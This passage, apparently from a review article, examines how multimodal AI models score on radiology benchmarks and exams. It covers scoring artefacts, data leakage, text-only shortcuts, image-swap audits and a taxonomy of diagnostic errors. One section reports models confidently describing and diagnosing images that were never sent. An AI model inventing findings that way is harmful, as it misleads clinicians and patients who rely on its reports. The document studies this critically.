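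The figure of 46.7% is also lower than the average share of physicians' answers that were right, 50.1%, because Sheng and colleagues counted a case as correct only if at least half of the physicians chose the right answer. With five options, the right answer can be the most popular, with 45% of the votes, and the case still counts as a failure. They cite an earlier study by Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, which pooled the voters' answers to each case into a single collective answer. On that study's selection of cases, the collective answer was right 90.8% of the time, against about 59% for Claude 3 models. Sheng and colleagues reasonably object that no patient gets the pooled opinion of thousands of doctors. Even so, visitors to the same website scored about 47% in one paper and 91% in the other, and much of that gap is probably due to how the researchers counted the votes.

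Of the 272 cases, only 65 were radiology images, and more than half showed physical signs that a doctor would see when examining the patient. On the radiology cases, GPT-4o scored 84.6%, Claude 3.7 scored 81.5% and the voters scored 53.5%. Because there were so few of these cases, the 95% interval for GPT-4o is wide, from 74% to 91%. Sheng and colleagues also cite a study by Suh and colleagues in which junior faculty radiologists scored 80.9% on Image Challenge cases and GPT-4o scored 59.6%.

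Radiologists also want to know the patient's history, so a gain of 28 to 42 points from the text isn't a fault in itself. Occasionally, though, the text turned a right answer into a wrong one, in eight cases for GPT-4o and six for Claude 3.7. In one case, both models identified nocardiosis, a bacterial infection, from a brain scan and a microscope picture, but switched to listeriosis, another infection, when the text added that the patient was elderly and had a weakened immune system.

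To find out what the image adds, researchers also have to test the text by itself. Zhou, Wang and colleagues did this with 200 cases in June 2025 (*Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge*, 2026). Claude 4 Opus scored 92% with both image and text, 89% with the text alone and 54% with the image alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.5%, 90% and 65%. Removing the image made no statistically significant difference for either model. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored above 91% in all three conditions, while every other model did far worse with the image alone. It may be better at reading images, but its training data may also have included the cases, because the journal publishes the answers. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out such prior exposure for the models they tested.

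Zhou and colleagues recruited three medical students and an attending physician in internal medicine as human readers, but no radiologists. The readers had no time limit and could not look things up. Their scores ranged from 38.5% for one of the students to 70.5% for the physician.

### The simulated radiology fellowship

Harrison.ai set a more demanding test. To qualify as a radiologist in the United Kingdom, a doctor must pass the examinations for the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR). Until 2025 the final part included a "rapid reporting" paper, in which candidates had 35 minutes to read 30 plain X-rays, about half of them normal. They wrote "normal" or the key diagnosis for each one. A right answer earned two marks, and the pass mark was 54 out of 60, equivalent to 27 right answers.

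In 2024 the company reported that Harrison.Rad 1, the predecessor of Harrison.Rad 1.5, had scored 51.4 out of 60 on a simulation of this exam paper. That is below the pass mark, but every other model the company tested scored less than half marks. Mall and colleagues repeat the 51.4 figure and note that only 40% to 59% of human candidates pass at the first attempt.

In 2025 the college replaced rapid reporting with a paper in which candidates describe what they see in 25 abnormal cases. Each case is worth up to five marks, for a total of 125. Examiners set the pass mark by the Angoff method, in which each of them estimates how many marks a candidate who only just deserves to pass would get on each case. The estimates are added up over the cases and averaged over the examiners, so a harder paper has a lower pass mark. On the 16 papers that Mall and colleagues simulated, the pass mark ranged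 from 69.3 to 77.3 and averaged 73.2, a little under three marks per case.

| System | Old format: papers passed, out of 70 | New format: papers passed, out of 16 | New format: mean mark, out of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | 11 | 10 | 74.8 |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 17 | 8 | 63.5 |
| Harrison.Rad 1 | 7 | 8 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 36.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 23.6 |
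| MedGemma 27B | 0 | 0 | 21.7 |

Harrison.Rad 1.5+ is Harrison.Rad 1.5 with added software that can consult the company's other systems. Mall and colleagues write that Harrison.Rad 1.5 is the only system that met the passing standard. Their results don't quite support this, because Harrison.Rad 1 passed 8 of the 16 new papers, as many as Harrison.Rad 1.5. The claim seems to rest on median marks, which were 73.5 for Harrison.Rad 1.5, just above the average cut-off, and 71.0 for Harrison.Rad 1, just below it. Harrison.Rad 1.5's mean mark is about ten below the cut-off, so it must have done very badly on some papers. It passed about a quarter of the old papers.

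Harrison.ai, the developer, built and ran all of these tests. The real examinations are not public, so it assembled its own papers from X-rays it had not used in training. It also estimated the cut-offs, with spot checks by its own radiologists, and a language model marked the answers to the new papers. The published results include no human candidates. Mall and colleagues mention that their experts' cut-off was much lower than the estimated one, at "~50%". GPT-5.4's average would still fail if that means half of the 125 marks, but would pass if it means half of the estimated cut-off, or about 37 marks.

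The general-purpose models also ran under restrictive settings. The company limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens per answer, compared with 300 for its own models, and switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning. Better settings might have raised their marks, but the restrictions are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Gemini 3 Flash passed nothing even with reasoning switched on and a 512-token limit.

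The format of the questions made a large difference. Mall and colleagues also tested the models on 13,390 multiple-choice questions that asked for a diagnosis, where random guessing would score 25%. Harrison.Rad 1.5 got 82.0% right, MedGemma 27B 79.3% and GPT-5.4 77.6%. MedGemma came within three points of Harrison.Rad, which had passed half of the written papers, yet MedGemma averaged fewer than 22 marks out of 125 on those papers, which offered no options to choose from. The two tests used different mixtures of cases, but a gap this large suggests that picking a diagnosis from a list is much easier than finding it on the image.

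### Two radiology question sets from 2026

Newer general-purpose models have done better on radiology questions, though their scores vary greatly with the questions. In *Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models* (April 2026), Huang, Samvelian and colleagues tested models on the 2022 edition of the American College of Radiology's in-training examination, which US residents take to track their progress and which has 42 written questions and 64 with images. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested models between December 2025 and January 2026 on 298 questions in Chinese and English, 198 of them with images.

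| Question set | Model | Text questions | Image questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US in-training examination | Gemini 3 Pro | 95.2% | 64.1% | 76.4% |
| US in-training examination | ChatGPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 60.9% | 72.6% |
| US in-training examination | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 46.9% | 65.1% |
| Chinese and English set | Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 85.9% | 89.9% |
| Chinese and English set | GPT-5.2 | 91.0% | 71.7% | 78.2% |

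Gemini 3 Pro scored 22 points higher on Liu and colleagues' image questions than on the other study's. Liu and colleagues accepted only images that two radiologists considered clear and diagnostic, and drew most of their English questions from the Image Challenge and from Radiopaedia, a free teaching website. Either choice could have made the set easier for models, and neither study can show which one mattered. GPT-5.2 scored 89.9% on the English questions and 68.1% on the Chinese ones, but the Chinese questions came from professional qualification examinations, so the gap may reflect the source as much as the language.

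Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group. Huang and colleagues did not test people either, but they cite a 2024 study by Payne and colleagues in which residents answered the same 106 questions. Residents in their second year after medical school, usually the first year of radiology training, scored 52.8%, and those a year further on scored 61.9%. All five multimodal models that Huang and colleagues tested had higher overall scores than both groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got more than half of the image questions wrong, but its answers to the written questions raised its total, so the overall score is weak evidence of how well a model reads scans.

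Results on other image questions are similar. In *Performance of multimodal large language models*, Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026) removed all clinical context from 208 image questions for medical students, about a third of them in radiology. The best model, ChatGPT-5.1, scored 75.5%.

### Why a pass means less for a model

An examination can test only a sample of what a radiologist does. It works for people because those who have the tested skills tend to have the untested ones too. A trainee who passes the FRCR has spent years reading scans under supervision. Someone who can describe 25 abnormal X-rays well has almost certainly also learned to check last year's X-ray, to notice when an image is too blurred to judge and to phone the ward about a collapsed lung. The examination tests none of this directly, but examiners can reasonably infer it from the mark. The Angoff method relies on the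 same assumption, since its imaginary borderline candidate is a person with normal training.

Models learn differently from doctors, so a model may have one skill without others that a doctor would usually have too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93% on written questions and 47% on image questions, which would be a strange result for a resident. Small changes to a question can also affect a model's score more than they should. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* cites an experiment by Bedi and colleagues, who replaced the correct answer in text questions from a medical examination benchmark with "None of the other answers". GPT-4o's score fell from 85.3% to 48.5%. People would probably lose some marks too, because ruling out every option is harder than recognising the right one, but a fall of 37 points suggests that the model often relied on recognising familiar answers.

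Spain selects doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists for specialty training with national multiple-choice examinations. García-Hidalgo (2026) gave 839 questions from the January 2026 papers to GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, in 12 configurations, the best of which scored 94.8%. García-Hidalgo also measured how easy each question was for people, by the share of candidates who got it right, and for the models, by the share of configurations that did. The correlation between the two was 0.40 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.45).

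If the models were simply stronger candidates, they should mostly have missed the questions that people found hard. García-Hidalgo simulated models with the same advantage over people on every question and got a correlation of 0.63. The real correlation is well below that, so the questions that are hard for models only partly overlap with those that are hard for people. A model that scores 95% may therefore miss questions that nearly every candidate gets right, and a hospital can't assume that the model's errors will fall on the cases a doctor would think to double-check. The study is limited as evidence about radiology because the examinations were general, and because all 12 configurations answered the same 81% of the questions correctly, which left few errors to compare. However, the models did worse on questions associated with images, even when they received the images.

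García-Hidalgo also cautions that the results do not invalidate the examinations for human candidates, and there is a case for testing models with them too, because they give researchers a common, public yardstick. Anyone with permission can test each new model on the same 106 in-training questions, and the results show progress. On the image questions, GPT-4 scored 45.4% in Payne and colleagues' 2024 study and Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.1% in Huang and colleagues' 2026 study. Zhou and colleagues argue that models should succeed on clean, standardised cases before researchers try them on messier ones. A failure is also informative, because a model that can't describe the main abnormality on a textbook X-ray is not ready to draft reports, whatever its settings or prompts.

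Public tests have public answers, which models may have memorised. Zuo and colleagues reworded their questions to reduce this risk, and their checks suggested that it was low, but many other tests use the published wording. Tests also share sources, so results that look independent may not be. Image Challenge cases make up 71 of Liu and colleagues' 298 questions, and MedXpertQA also draws on the Image Challenge, as well as on the American College of Radiology's in-training examination.

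## Do the models use the image?

In June 2025, a model outscored three trainees on the largest benchmark of short questions about chest X-rays. In March 2026, researchers reported that a model that cannot accept images had also outscored the same trainees. Such a benchmark ought to be harder to pass without the images than examination questions, which often come with a patient history that gives away much of the answer.

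### ReXVQA and the model without X-rays

In *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) turned the reports of 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems into about 695,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the text of the reports alone. About 36% concern findings that are present, and a similar share concern findings that are absent. Another 21% ask for the likely diagnosis, and the rest ask about location or measurements.

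Radiologists checked 120 early questions and found that 10.8% had more than one valid answer and 3.3% mentioned findings that were not in the reports. Most of these problems came from questions about absent findings, because reports leave out many absent findings. Pal and colleagues revised their procedure and later found only two errors in a set of 300 questions.

They then tested eight models on 41,007 questions they had kept private. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma got 83.2% right, and the next best model got 66.6%. On a random sample of 200 questions, MedGemma scored 83.84% and three radiology trainees scored 65.66%, 69.70% and 77.27%.

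Pal and colleagues call this the first time AI consistently exceeded "expert human evaluation" of chest X-rays, but none of the readers was a certified radiologist. The paper's first version sometimes calls them radiologists, and the conference version calls them senior radiology residents. The percentages fit 198 scored questions better than 200, which would put MedGemma 13 questions ahead of the best trainee. With that many questions, the 95% intervals are 78% to 88% for MedGemma and 71% to 83% for the trainee.

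In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) tested how well a model could do on the same benchmark without any X-rays. They took a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a language model that accepts only text, and trained it on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public questions with the images removed. On questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading multimodal models in their comparison and scored more than 10 points above the average of the human readers. If those readers were Pal and colleagues' three trainees, whose average was 70.9%, the text-only model also beat the best of them. Qwen2.5 came out nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training is unlikely to have included the questions.

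This shows that a model can outscore the trainees using only the wording of ReXVQA's questions, but not that MedGemma did so. The Stanford model was trained on 100,000 questions by the same question-writer. MedGemma probably had no such training, because Google released it before the benchmark was published. The trainees hadn't practised on such questions either, so comparing them with the Stanford model is rather unfair.

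A text-only control, like Zhou and colleagues' test of the picture quiz without its images, would check this directly. If MedGemma still scored about 84% without the X-rays, its score would be weak evidence that it can read them. Pal and colleagues did not include this control, but their results provide some indirect evidence. On questions about absent findings, two general-purpose models, Eagle2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 86%, and MedGemma scored 85%. On questions about findings that were present, the general-purpose models scored 54% and 62%, while MedGemma again scored 85%. MedGemma's advantage on these questions could come from better vision or from better knowledge of what chest X-ray reports usually contain.

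### How the wording gives answers away

Some questions contain obvious clues to the answer. A model asked where the tip of the feeding tube lies can infer that the patient has a feeding tube and pick the place where such tubes usually end. If asked what disease is visible in the lung, it can answer "pneumonia", which is common enough to be right fairly often. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) gives examples of such shortcuts, although its own questions are much harder to answer from text alone.

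The answer options can also contain clues. If three options describe serious diseases and one describes mild scarring, a model that has seen thousands of similar questions may have learned how often the mild one is correct. When a language model writes the questions, patterns in its wording can become clues as well. It might word correct options more precisely than wrong ones. A person reading a few dozen questions would be unlikely to notice this, but a model trained on 100,000 of them could learn the pattern.

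Asadi and colleagues found signs that models use more than the obvious clues. They gave GPT-5.1 questions without the images, either leaving the image out without comment or telling the model that it was missing and asking for a best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories when it was asked to guess. A text-only control that announces the missing image may therefore underestimate how much a model can get from the text. The paper does not establish why the scores differed, and the request to guess may also have changed how much effort the model put into the question.

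### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described or interpreted the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding a commonly used instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

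The models invented specific findings. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a missing chest X-ray, concluding that there was no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro reported a stroke in a named part of the left side of the brain. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing image, it gave more diseases than normal results, and its frequent answers included heart attacks and melanoma. These requests stated that an image was attached, so the model had been misled. GPT-5 also judged whether answers admitted that the image was missing, which adds some uncertainty to the rates.

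The models' responses mentioned the missing image more often in the ordinary chat apps than through the programming interfaces that hospital software would use. In a hospital, an upload could fail without anyone noticing, because the draft report would look normal. Software can guard against this by checking that the image has arrived before it calls the model. The experiment shows less about what a model does when it receives the image.

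### Removing the questions that need no image

To measure how much of a benchmark score depends on images, Asadi and colleagues divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Across four models and six benchmarks, three of them medical, this ratio averaged 70% to 80%. They conclude that in every case the models got more from the text than they gained from the images.

Guessing alone makes this ratio high. On a yes-or-no benchmark such as VQA-RAD, random guesses score 50%, so a model that scores 71% with images would have a ratio of about 70% even if it had learned nothing from the text. The paper's counts also conflict with the claim about every case. On MedXpertQA's 2,000 image questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them, so the images added 39.9 points, slightly more than it scored from the text alone.

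The researchers also built cleaned benchmarks by running three models without images and removing every question that at least one model answered correctly. They then tested the models with images on the remaining questions, which included 514 of MedXpertQA's 2,000 image questions.

| Model | All 2,000 questions, no images | All 2,000 questions, with images | Remaining 514 questions, with images |
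|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |

Part of GPT-5.1's large fall from 65.5% to 41.1% comes from the cleaning itself. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so cleaning would remove almost half of a benchmark even if every question required the image. Cleaning also removes questions that a model could have answered from either the image or the text, and it keeps those whose wording points to a wrong answer. On a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's cleaned score was 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

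Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are only good for comparing the models used in the cleaning. As an estimate of GPT-5.1's visual skill, 65.5% is too high and 41.1% is probably too low. But 41.1% is still about twice what guessing would give, on questions that all three models had got wrong without the image, so the images did help. The human baseline for MedXpertQA, about 45%, covers the full set of questions, and none exists for the 514, so the cleaned benchmark can't show whether the models are better than those students and trainees.

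### Questions that leak into training data

A model may also answer without the image because the question was in its training data. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two medical benchmarks when the instructions included the benchmark's name, which suggests that it had learned something about those benchmarks in training.

Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, looked for signs that benchmark questions had leaked into the training data of open models, whose inner workings outsiders can examine. One test uses the order of the questions. A model that was never trained on a benchmark should assign the same probability to its questions in any order. If it assigns a higher probability to the published order than to thousands of random shuffles, the benchmark file was probably in its training data.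 On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, a large medical benchmark, all five medical and general models tested positive, while an older model with no medical training tested negative. VQA-RAD showed no sign of leakage in any of the four models tested on it.

Xu and colleagues also compared benchmark images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers. For one benchmark, SLAKE, the match rate was 19.8% by one method and 4.2% by a stricter one. They inspected the 20 images that the stricter method flagged and found that the matches were images of the same kind and view from other patients, with at most one doubtful case. Two other popular ways to detect leaks failed because they also flagged the older model, which could not have seen the medical data. A finding that a benchmark is contaminated or clean therefore depends on the detector and on whether researchers tested it on a model that could not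 have seen the data.

Models can underuse images even when the test questions probably did not leak into their training data. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) tested for leakage by asking models to pick the original wording of a question from a set of paraphrases. The models showed negligible recall of the originals, but the paper still concludes that they underuse visual evidence. The leakage result is tentative because the standard version of this test names a well-known benchmark, and this benchmark was new.

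### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that when an image is attached, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used it. Removing the image is also an imperfect test, because the score then depends on the model's default answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the X-ray and kept the question the same.

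Their June 2026 audit covered eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download. Five were large multimodal models, two were text-only controls, and the eighth was RAD-DINO, an image encoder with a simple classifier on top, which received only the image. The audit used 2,548 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray showed fluid around the lungs. For each question about a finding, the researchers tried two replacement X-rays from other patients, one with the same answer and one with the opposite answer.

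For example, a model may correctly answer "yes" when asked whether a patient has a collapsed lung. After the first swap, the new patient also has a collapsed lung, so the answer should still be "yes". After the second, the new patient doesn't have one, so the answer should change to "no". Over all the questions a system had answered correctly, a perfect reader would keep 100% of its answers after the first swap and change 100% after the second.

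| System | Answers kept, same-answer swap | Answers changed, opposite-answer swap | Accuracy on all questions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 68.8% | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 65.0% | Uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 58.2% | Uses the image |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 72.2%, on findings only | Uses the image |
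| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 46.6% | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 47.9% | Ignores the image |
| MedGemma-27B (text only) | 100% | 0% | 55.3% | Receives no image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 100% | 0% | 40.7% | Receives no image |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral-Small changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same (13.6%) as when it was reversed (15.0%), so the changes had little to do with the finding. The other three multimodal models made some use of the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when a second patient's X-ray showed the opposite, and so were wrong for that patient.

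The rule sorted the systems into the same groups on 1,380 questions about X-rays from a different hospital. MedGemma fell into the group that uses the image. This is the best available evidence on the question that ReXVQA left open, but it is indirect because it comes from a later version of MedGemma answering different questions.

One control, a larger MedGemma that received no images, scored 55.3% and beat two of the multimodal models. This was only slightly better than answering "no" every time, which would have scored 52.0%. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, and "yes" was therefore always correct, the control scored 91.8%, higher than any model that used the image, because it said "yes" to most questions about findings. On the 1,976 questions that do depend on the X-ray, its balanced accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 63.4% for Gemma-4, 61.0% for Qwen3-VL and 57.4%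 for MedGemma-1.5. The image therefore added only a few points for some of the models.

Lotfinia and colleagues also compared the systems with two certified radiologists, who had eight and ten years of experience. The radiologists read 200 X-rays, half with the finding in question and half without. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems that used the image gave false alarms on 40% to 49% of the X-rays without the finding.

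A second set shows how much the choice of cases matters. All 80 of its X-rays had the finding. Three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% because it answers "yes" to everything. Reporting only this set could make a model that ignores X-rays appear better at reading them than three radiologists.

The researchers also covered the part of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as the evidence. If a model relied on that part, its answer should change. The three multimodal models that used the image changed 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers. These rates fall between those of the radiologists, who changed 38.4% and 13.3% on a smaller set of the same kind. Some findings leave traces elsewhere in the image, and some of the marked boxes were inaccurate, so this is a weaker test than the swap. The models' stated probabilities did not help identify which correct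 answers depended on the marked area. Gemma-4 was on average 97.9% confident in those that did and 99.7% confident in those that did not.

The conditions favoured the radiologists somewhat. They saw images 512 pixels wide, while the systems saw images 224 pixels wide and had to answer in one word. Software extracted the correct answers to most questions from old reports. The replacement X-ray could also differ from the original in other ways, for example by showing a tube that often accompanies the finding, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the model recognised the finding itself. The audit did not include GPT, Gemini or Claude, which may do better. Researchers could run the same test on those models, because swapping images requires access only to a model's answers.

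### A board examination with and without images

*Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025) applied a simpler version of the test to general-purpose models from the large companies. It used 233 image questions from the Japan Diagnostic Radiology Board Examination, which candidates may take after at least five years of radiology training. Each question had five options and one to four images, mostly CT and MRI. Between 18 April and 1 May 2025, the researchers gave each question to eight models, once with the images and once without.

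| Model | With images | Without images | Extra correct answers with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72% | 67% | 12 |
| o4-mini | 70% | 65% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 59% | 25 |
| GPT-4.5 | 67% | 59% | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 55% | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 57% | −5 |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 48% | 8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 42% | 44% | −5 |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on an image-based radiology examination, but it answered two-thirds of the questions correctly without seeing the images. With the images it answered 12 more correctly, a gain that could be due to chance. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 improved by a statistically significant amount, and GPT-4.5's improvement (p = 0.03) would not be significant after correcting for testing eight models. Gemini gained the most from the images, especially on MRI, where its score rose from 49% to 67%. The gain from the images is more relevant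 to reading scans than the total score.

In the text-only condition, the models were told that there were no images, so if Asadi and colleagues are right about guessing, the scores without images may be somewhat low. Hirano and colleagues had no human candidates to compare with. The examiners don't publish answers, so the correct ones were set by consensus among at least three certified radiologists. Only members of the Japanese radiology society can download the exam papers, which makes leakage less likely but doesn't rule it out.

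Doctors have also checked the explanations that models give for their answers. In the best-known early example, a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, GPT-4 with vision matched physicians' accuracy on the *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz, but physicians found flaws in its explanations for 35.5% of the answers it got right. They found mistakes in the image description for 27.2% of these answers, in the reasoning for 12.4% and in the medical knowledge for 8.9%. In one case, the model described three CT images when there were two. One physician judged each explanation. Some cases had a second judge, and the two agreed only moderately about the image descriptions. The study did not examine the physicians' own reasoning in the same way.

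Newer models' explanations were rated higher. In the Japanese study, two radiology doctors, one certified and one with two years of experience, rated the models' explanations for 92 questions on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. The median ratings were 4 and 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4 and 4.5 for o3, 3 from both raters for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 2 from both for GPT-4 Turbo. An explanation that correctly describes a small calcification in a tumour is better evidence that a model used the scan than a correct multiple-choice answer is. But it isn't proof, because Asadi and colleagues' text-only model wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

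## How do models compare with radiologists on difficult cases?

The wording of a question can give away its answer. Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a benchmark introduced in September 2025 by Datta and colleagues at Ashoka University in India, is a stricter test because it shows the reader a single case image with no patient history or answer options. The team keeps the cases private, so they are unlikely to be in the models' training data. Radiologists beat every model by a wide margin on the first version. On the second, in 2026, they still led on the main score, but the best model nearly matched them on plain accuracy.

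### Fifty hard cases, September 2025

Suvrankar Datta, the radiologist who leads the project, told ReachMD, a broadcaster for doctors, that the idea for it came from the launch of a well-known model, where a patient described asking a chatbot which of two treatments to choose. His group wanted to know what happens when patients photograph a scan at home and ask a chatbot for the diagnosis, so it tested the models through their ordinary websites, with the reasoning modes switched on.

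The team picked the 50 X-ray, CT and MRI cases to be difficult. They prompted each model to act as a certified radiologist and give the single most specific diagnosis on one line. Blinded experts marked the answers and could give partial credit for a near miss. Four certified radiologists and four trainees read the same cases. GPT-5 did best of the five models in the original test, ahead of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The team tested Gemini 3 Pro on the same cases two months later.

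| Reader | Test | Marks out of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four certified radiologists, average | September 2025 | 41.5 | 83% |
| Four trainees, average | September 2025 | 22.5 | 45% |
| GPT-5, website | September 2025 | 15 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, website, one run | November 2025 | 25.5 | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, programming interface, average of three runs | November 2025 | 28.5 | 57% |

The 53-point gap between the radiologists and GPT-5 is far too large for the small number of cases to explain. GPT-5's 15-point deficit against the trainees is less certain, because there were only four trainees.

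Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high increased its average response time from 10 seconds to 66 but improved its accuracy by only one percentage point, to 26%.

The researchers also ran each model three times and used kappa to measure whether it succeeded on the same cases. Kappa is 1 when runs agree completely and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. GPT-5 averaged 0.64, Grok-4 0.41 and Claude Opus 4.1 −0.01. Kappa also falls towards zero when a model gets almost every case wrong, so Claude's figure may reflect low accuracy as much as inconsistency. Even GPT-5 could get a case right in one run and wrong in another.

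One of the published cases is a CT scan of a Spigelian hernia, a rare hernia through the side of the abdominal wall. The five models gave five different diagnoses, all wrong: a dying patch of abdominal fat, a bowel telescoped into itself, a twisted bowel, a blocked bowel and a swollen aorta. Claude diagnosed the blocked bowel. In its displayed reasoning, it added that one image could not show the cause, and it listed a hernia among the possibilities. That remark would have been useful in a radiologist's report because it would prompt someone to look for the hernia, but the one-line answer format left it out.

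The format probably cost the radiologists something too, since its restrictions resemble a patient's question to a chatbot more than a radiologist's working day.

### Did Gemini 3 Pro overtake the trainees?

The ranking changed quickly. On 20 November, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model was the first general-purpose model to beat the trainees, by 51% to 45%.

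One example of the improvement is a case of acute appendicitis. GPT-5 had wavered between a telescoped bowel and Crohn's disease and wrongly chose the first. Gemini 3 Pro found the appendix, described its swollen wall and the inflamed fat around it, ruled out five similar conditions and correctly diagnosed appendicitis. Appendicitis is one of the most common surgical emergencies, so the case must have been difficult for some reason other than the disease being rare.

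The claim about the trainees relies on an overall score of 45%, which is inconsistent with the original paper's breakdown by type of scan, where they scored 57%, 58% and 53%. An average over all 50 cases must lie between the lowest and highest of these, whatever the mix of scans. Either one set of figures is wrong or the researchers calculated them in different ways.

If the breakdown is right, the trainees scored between 53% and 58% overall. Gemini 3 Pro would then be slightly behind them with its 51% on the website, and about level with its 57% through the programming interface. The three runs behind that 57% ranged from 26 to 30 marks. With so few cases and trainees, it is safer to say that Gemini 3 Pro reached roughly the trainees' level. The finding that it trails certified radiologists is more secure, because even 57% is 26 points below their score.

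### How the readings went wrong

Radiologists and psychologists on the team read the models' displayed reasoning and sorted the mistakes into three groups: perceptual errors about what is in the image, interpretive errors about what it means, and communication errors in how the conclusion follows from the description. The examples all come from GPT-5.

| Group | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Missing a visible finding | In a patient whose ureter (the tube from kidney to bladder) ballooned into the bladder, GPT-5 did not report the ballooning |
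| Perceptual | Reporting a finding that isn't there | In the same patient, it described many cysts in both kidneys, which looked normal, and diagnosed an inherited kidney disease |
| Perceptual | Putting a finding in the wrong place | It saw a parasitic cyst in the middle of the chest but did not place it inside the heart |
| Interpretive | Attaching the wrong meaning to a finding | It noticed that the collarbone was raised, a sign of a separated joint at the top of the shoulder, but answered that the shoulder itself was dislocated |
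| Interpretive | Settling on a diagnosis too early | In a rare malformation of the brainstem and cerebellum, it considered only one part of the brainstem and named a different disease |
| Communication | Contradicting its own description | It described overinflated lungs and a narrow heart, then concluded that the chest X-ray was normal |

The team also described four patterns of bias that can accompany any of these errors. One is anchoring, in which the model keeps its first guess despite contrary evidence. GPT-5 assumed that both of a child's hips were displaced, briefly noted signs that part of one thigh bone had not formed, and then returned to its first idea. Another is availability bias, in which the model favours familiar diseases over rare ones. GPT-5 answered "pneumonia" or "pulmonary embolism" for unusual malformations of the lung's blood vessels. A third is inattention, in which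 the model ignores a whole region of the image. In a patient with advanced liver disease, GPT-5 discussed a harmless artefact in the spleen but did not mention the shrunken liver.

The last pattern is framing, where the wording of the prompt shapes the answer. In one case, a patient's foot bones had fused abnormally in two places. GPT-5 identified both while reasoning but reported only one, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis. At least some of the wrong answers may therefore be caused by how the test was set up.

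The classification gives developers and doctors names for the errors they see, but it has no counts, so it can't show which error is most common. The reasoning a model displays may also differ from the computation that produced its answer. Datta and colleagues similarly describe the biases as observed tendencies, not established mechanisms.

A test with no medical content also points to perception as a weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a photograph. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. This is consistent with GPT-5's one-point gain from reasoning six times as long about a scan.

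### Confidence and "I don't know"

A reader who is often wrong can still be useful if they flag the answers they doubt. This depends on calibration, meaning that a reader who claims to be 80% sure is right about 80% of the time. A related skill is abstention, or declining to answer when the chance of error is too high. The first version of RadLE tested neither, because every reader had to name a diagnosis for every case.

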